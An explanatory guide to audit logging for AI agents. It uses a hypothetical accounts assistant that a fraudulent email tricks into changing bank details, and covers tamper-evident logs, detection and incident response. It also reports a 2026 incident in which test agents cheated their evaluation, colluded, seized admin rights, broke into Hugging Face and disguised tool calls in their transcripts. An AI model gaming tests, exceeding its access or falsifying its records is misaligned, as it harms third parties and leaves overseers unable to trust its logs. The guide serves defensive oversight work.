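Suppose that the original, undivided accounts assistant read the fraudulent email on Tuesday 1 December and changed the supplier's bank details. A debugging log might contain only "update_supplier: success". A fuller record, with invented values, could look like this:

| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | When did the change happen? |
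| User | Dana, who asked the assistant to deal with the morning's supplier mail | Who was the agent working for, and on what request? |
| Agent and model version | Accounts assistant 4.1, the exact model version, and the version of the standing instructions | Which software chose the action? |
| Input and its sources | Email M-5521, the sender's address as verified by the mail server, and a stored copy of the text | What had the agent read, and who wrote it? |
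| Tool call and arguments | `update_supplier`, supplier S-118, new account ending 4471 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 7 of policy version 12 | Which rule permitted the call? |
| Credential identifier | Token T-903 | Which access did the agent use, and what should staff revoke? |
| Downstream result | Account ending 9026 replaced by account ending 4471, ledger entry L-88213 | Did the change take effect, and what was there before? |
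| Linking identifier | Run R-2207, step 5 | Which other records belong to this action? |

The input field should cover everything in the model's context, including emails from much earlier in the run. The credential field should contain only the token's identifier, because anyone who read the log could use the token itself if it were recorded there. The result should come from the accounting system, because an agent can report a success that never happened.

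The harness creates the linking identifier at the start of a run and sends it with every call, so the mail server, policy check and accounting system can record it in their own logs. Without it, an investigator has to match records by time, which is unreliable when several agents are working at once.

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also want a record of exchanges between agents and of changes to an agent's identity or privileges. In one of their hypothetical examples, several agents share the work of approving payments and one payment goes wrong. The logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which agent caused the error. If the company splits the accounts assistant into a reader and a payer, the form passed between them therefore needs to include the run identifier.

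### Making alterations detectable

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect later changes. One way to build it uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second text with the same hash if the function is a good modern one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

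$$
h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)
$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th log entry, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. The chain begins with a fixed value, $h_0$. Suppose an intruder changes the second of three entries to "Viewed supplier S-118". With short, invented hashes, the result looks like this:

| Original entry | Original hash | Hash after the second entry changes |
|---|---|---|
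| 1. Read email M-5521 | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Changed bank account of supplier S-118 | 77e0 | 1b58 |
| 3. Scheduled Friday's payment to S-118 | c9d2 | e603 |

The third entry's text is unchanged, but its hash changes, and so does every later hash, because each calculation includes the previous entry's hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the stored hashes stop matching at the second entry.

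An intruder could also recalculate the later hashes, which would make the altered file consistent again. The company has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder cannot reach it, or sign it with a private key that is not on the logging machine. If an outside auditor holds c9d2, a file that ends in e603 fails the check. The outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the file, which leave a shorter but valid chain. A signature alone may not reveal them, because an intruder could restore an older file with its genuine signature. Entries written since the last outside copy remain unprotected, so frequent copies are safer.

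A chain cannot reveal an unrecorded event. If the harness never logged the change of bank details, the remaining entries would still form an intact chain. The company can find some omissions by comparing the harness's log with the accounting system's own log, where every change should match a tool call with the same run identifier. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems for this kind of comparison. The extra systems cost money and take staff time, and they are not independent if one administrator's account controls them all.

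### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee is not in the privileged IT group. The agencies therefore advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a human to approve any request to delete them.

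Software other than the agent should record what the agent does. The harness, the tool servers and the downstream systems can send entries to a logging service that accepts new entries but no edits. A coding agent that can run commands needs particular care, because it could alter a log file stored in its sandbox.

ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes write-once storage, where people can read entries but never change them. It also recommends encrypting the log and opening it only for formal investigations and regulatory audits. This protects the evidence well, but staff could not use the log to notice an attack in progress, so the company would need a second record for daily monitoring. The proposal promises a "legal safe harbor" but cites no law that provides one.

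### Why a complete record can still mislead

The assistant used a valid token, so the identity details in the record of the bank change look normal. The input field is more useful because it shows that the new account number first appeared in an email from outside the company. The company could search its logs for every change of bank details that came from an outside email. Genuine changes would also turn up, but they are rare enough for staff to check by telephone.

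An investigator may also be unable to reproduce what the agent did. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because a model's output is partly random and its surroundings change. If the assistant refuses the fraudulent request in a rerun, that does not prove the log wrong. A better test is to save the exact input, settings and tool results, then repeat the decision many times in a sandbox, with and without the email. If the assistant changes the bank details in 14 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email very probably caused the change. The test needs many model calls, and the provider must still offer the same version of the model.

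Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning is also model output and may leave out what influenced the decision. If the assistant wrote that the supplier had confirmed the new details, the log proves only that the model produced that sentence. Investigators would have to check the mail and telephone records to find out whether anyone had confirmed them. ASIS International wants logs to include three alternatives that the agent considered and rejected, but a model's account of those could be just as unreliable. The Five Eyes agencies make better use of stated intentions by recommending alerts when an agent's behaviour differs from them.

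### Size, personal data and secrets

Agent logs grow quickly because the harness sends the earlier conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds $s$ tokens and the software logs the whole prompt each time, the log of an $n$-step run contains

$$
s+2s+\dots+ns=\frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}
$$

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a run of 100 steps fills 5.05 million tokens of log, of which only 100,000 are new. The software can instead store each email or tool result once and list the identifiers of the items in each prompt, which makes this log about 50 times smaller. The investigator then needs a program to reassemble the prompts, and losing one stored item leaves a gap in every prompt that included it.

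ASIS International suggests an even smaller record, with a hash of every outside file the agent read in the ten minutes before a decision. The hash can prove that an email still in the mailbox is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover a deleted email from it. Ten minutes is also too short for a long session.

A full log of the accounts assistant would be valuable to a thief because it would contain bank details, prices, private correspondence and perhaps passwords pasted into emails. The company can mask such details in the everyday log and keep the full text encrypted in a separate store that only investigators can open. An ordinary hash does not hide a bank account number well. A UK account number usually has eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

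Deleting logs early protects privacy, but staff may not discover a fraud until months later. One compromise is to delete the text of emails first and keep the records of actions for longer. If the hash chain includes only a keyed hash of each email, staff can delete the text without breaking the chain. They could still show when the bank details changed and which message the agent had read, but not what the message said.

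### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which included tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together through a message board they had made. Prompt injection was not the cause. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

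The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the message board. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. METR tested the set by sampling messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It found the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. In a new sample of 100 messages,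 the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Any outside investigator could use this method to estimate how much of the evidence is missing.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. If two clock readings, $t_a$ and $t_b$, are $n$ steps apart, the estimated time of step $k$ is

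$$
t_k=t_a+\frac{k}{n}(t_b-t_a)
$$

This method assumes that every step took the same amount of time, so one slow tool call can distort the time estimates around it. The investigators checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI, among other tests, and found it quite accurate in most cases. They would not have needed to estimate times if each log entry had included a timestamp.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had disguised tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more successful forgery might leave no trace. OpenAI states in its technical report that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use a different record.

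*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the investigators' evidence for having no integrity protection. The criticism is fair, but a hash chain alone would not have exposed the disguised commands, because it would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. The operator would have needed a second record from outside the machine the agents had compromised.

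The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant the investigators could not run it again to test how it would behave under other conditions.

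Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, and in another case did not make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. METR expects other errors remain and could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents.

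OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so the report supports conclusions about the agents' conduct but not about how well OpenAI handled it.

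### Noticing an attack

David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. If the accounts assistant has no permission to edit bank details, a refused attempt to do so is a strong warning. Three refusals after three different emails suggest that somebody is testing the assistant. The log should distinguish refusals from ordinary errors, such as a server that did not respond, or the warnings will be hard to find.

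An attack that works the first time produces no refusals, so the company also needs an alert for rare actions that succeed, such as a change of bank details with no record of a telephone check. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend combining such rules with behavioural baselines, which describe what an agent normally does, and letting either trigger an alert or a pause. With a baseline, the company might notice that the assistant opened 400 supplier records in a day instead of its usual ten. The baseline could also cause a false alarm at the end of every financial year. ASIS International proposes suspending an agent whose reasoning departs from its baseline by more than 15%, but does not explain how to measure this or why 15% is the right limit.

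Hugging Face found the July intrusion by combining several signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helps the company sort real signals from the daily noise. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the job because the log contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

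OpenAI had received alerts before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, agents reached the internet the next day, and the break-in began on 11 July.

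OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could connect their records because both sets contained the same identifiers.

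Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This will stop some harmless work, but staff should no longer let an activity continue just because they cannot explain the alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already understood the incident when it made this judgement, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.

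### Stopping and reversing the damage

Suppose the finance team notices the changed bank details on Tuesday afternoon. It could respond in this order:

1. Pause the assistant and hold every payment to the affected supplier. Pausing the assistant alone would not stop Friday's payment run.
2. Copy the logs, the email and the assistant's memory before anyone restarts or rebuilds a system.
3. Revoke the assistant's credentials, including any refresh tokens, and confirm that the accounting system rejects them.
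4. Telephone the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived, then restore the old account number from the log.
5. Search for other actions that followed the email, and for the fraudster's account number in other suppliers' records.
6. Restart the assistant only after removing its permission to edit bank details.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to return a system to a known good state. Restoring the whole ledger to Monday's version would also erase every genuine change since then. With the old value from the log, staff can reverse just one entry. If the team finds the fraud the following week, it can still correct the ledger, but recovering the money will depend on the banks.

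### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains.

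The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An assistant that pays suppliers probably belongs to neither group, although accounting and data-protection laws may still apply to its records.

Two standards in preparation support Article 12 of the AI Act, which contains the duty to record events. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common requirements and an information model for recording events, for use with a risk management system. The European one, prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its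 final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage.

Both drafts cover AI systems in general, so they may omit details that matter for agents, such as which email led to which tool call. A company that buys an accounts assistant now should list the log fields it needs in the contract. It should also ask the vendor to reconstruct a test payment from the logs alone before the assistant handles real money.
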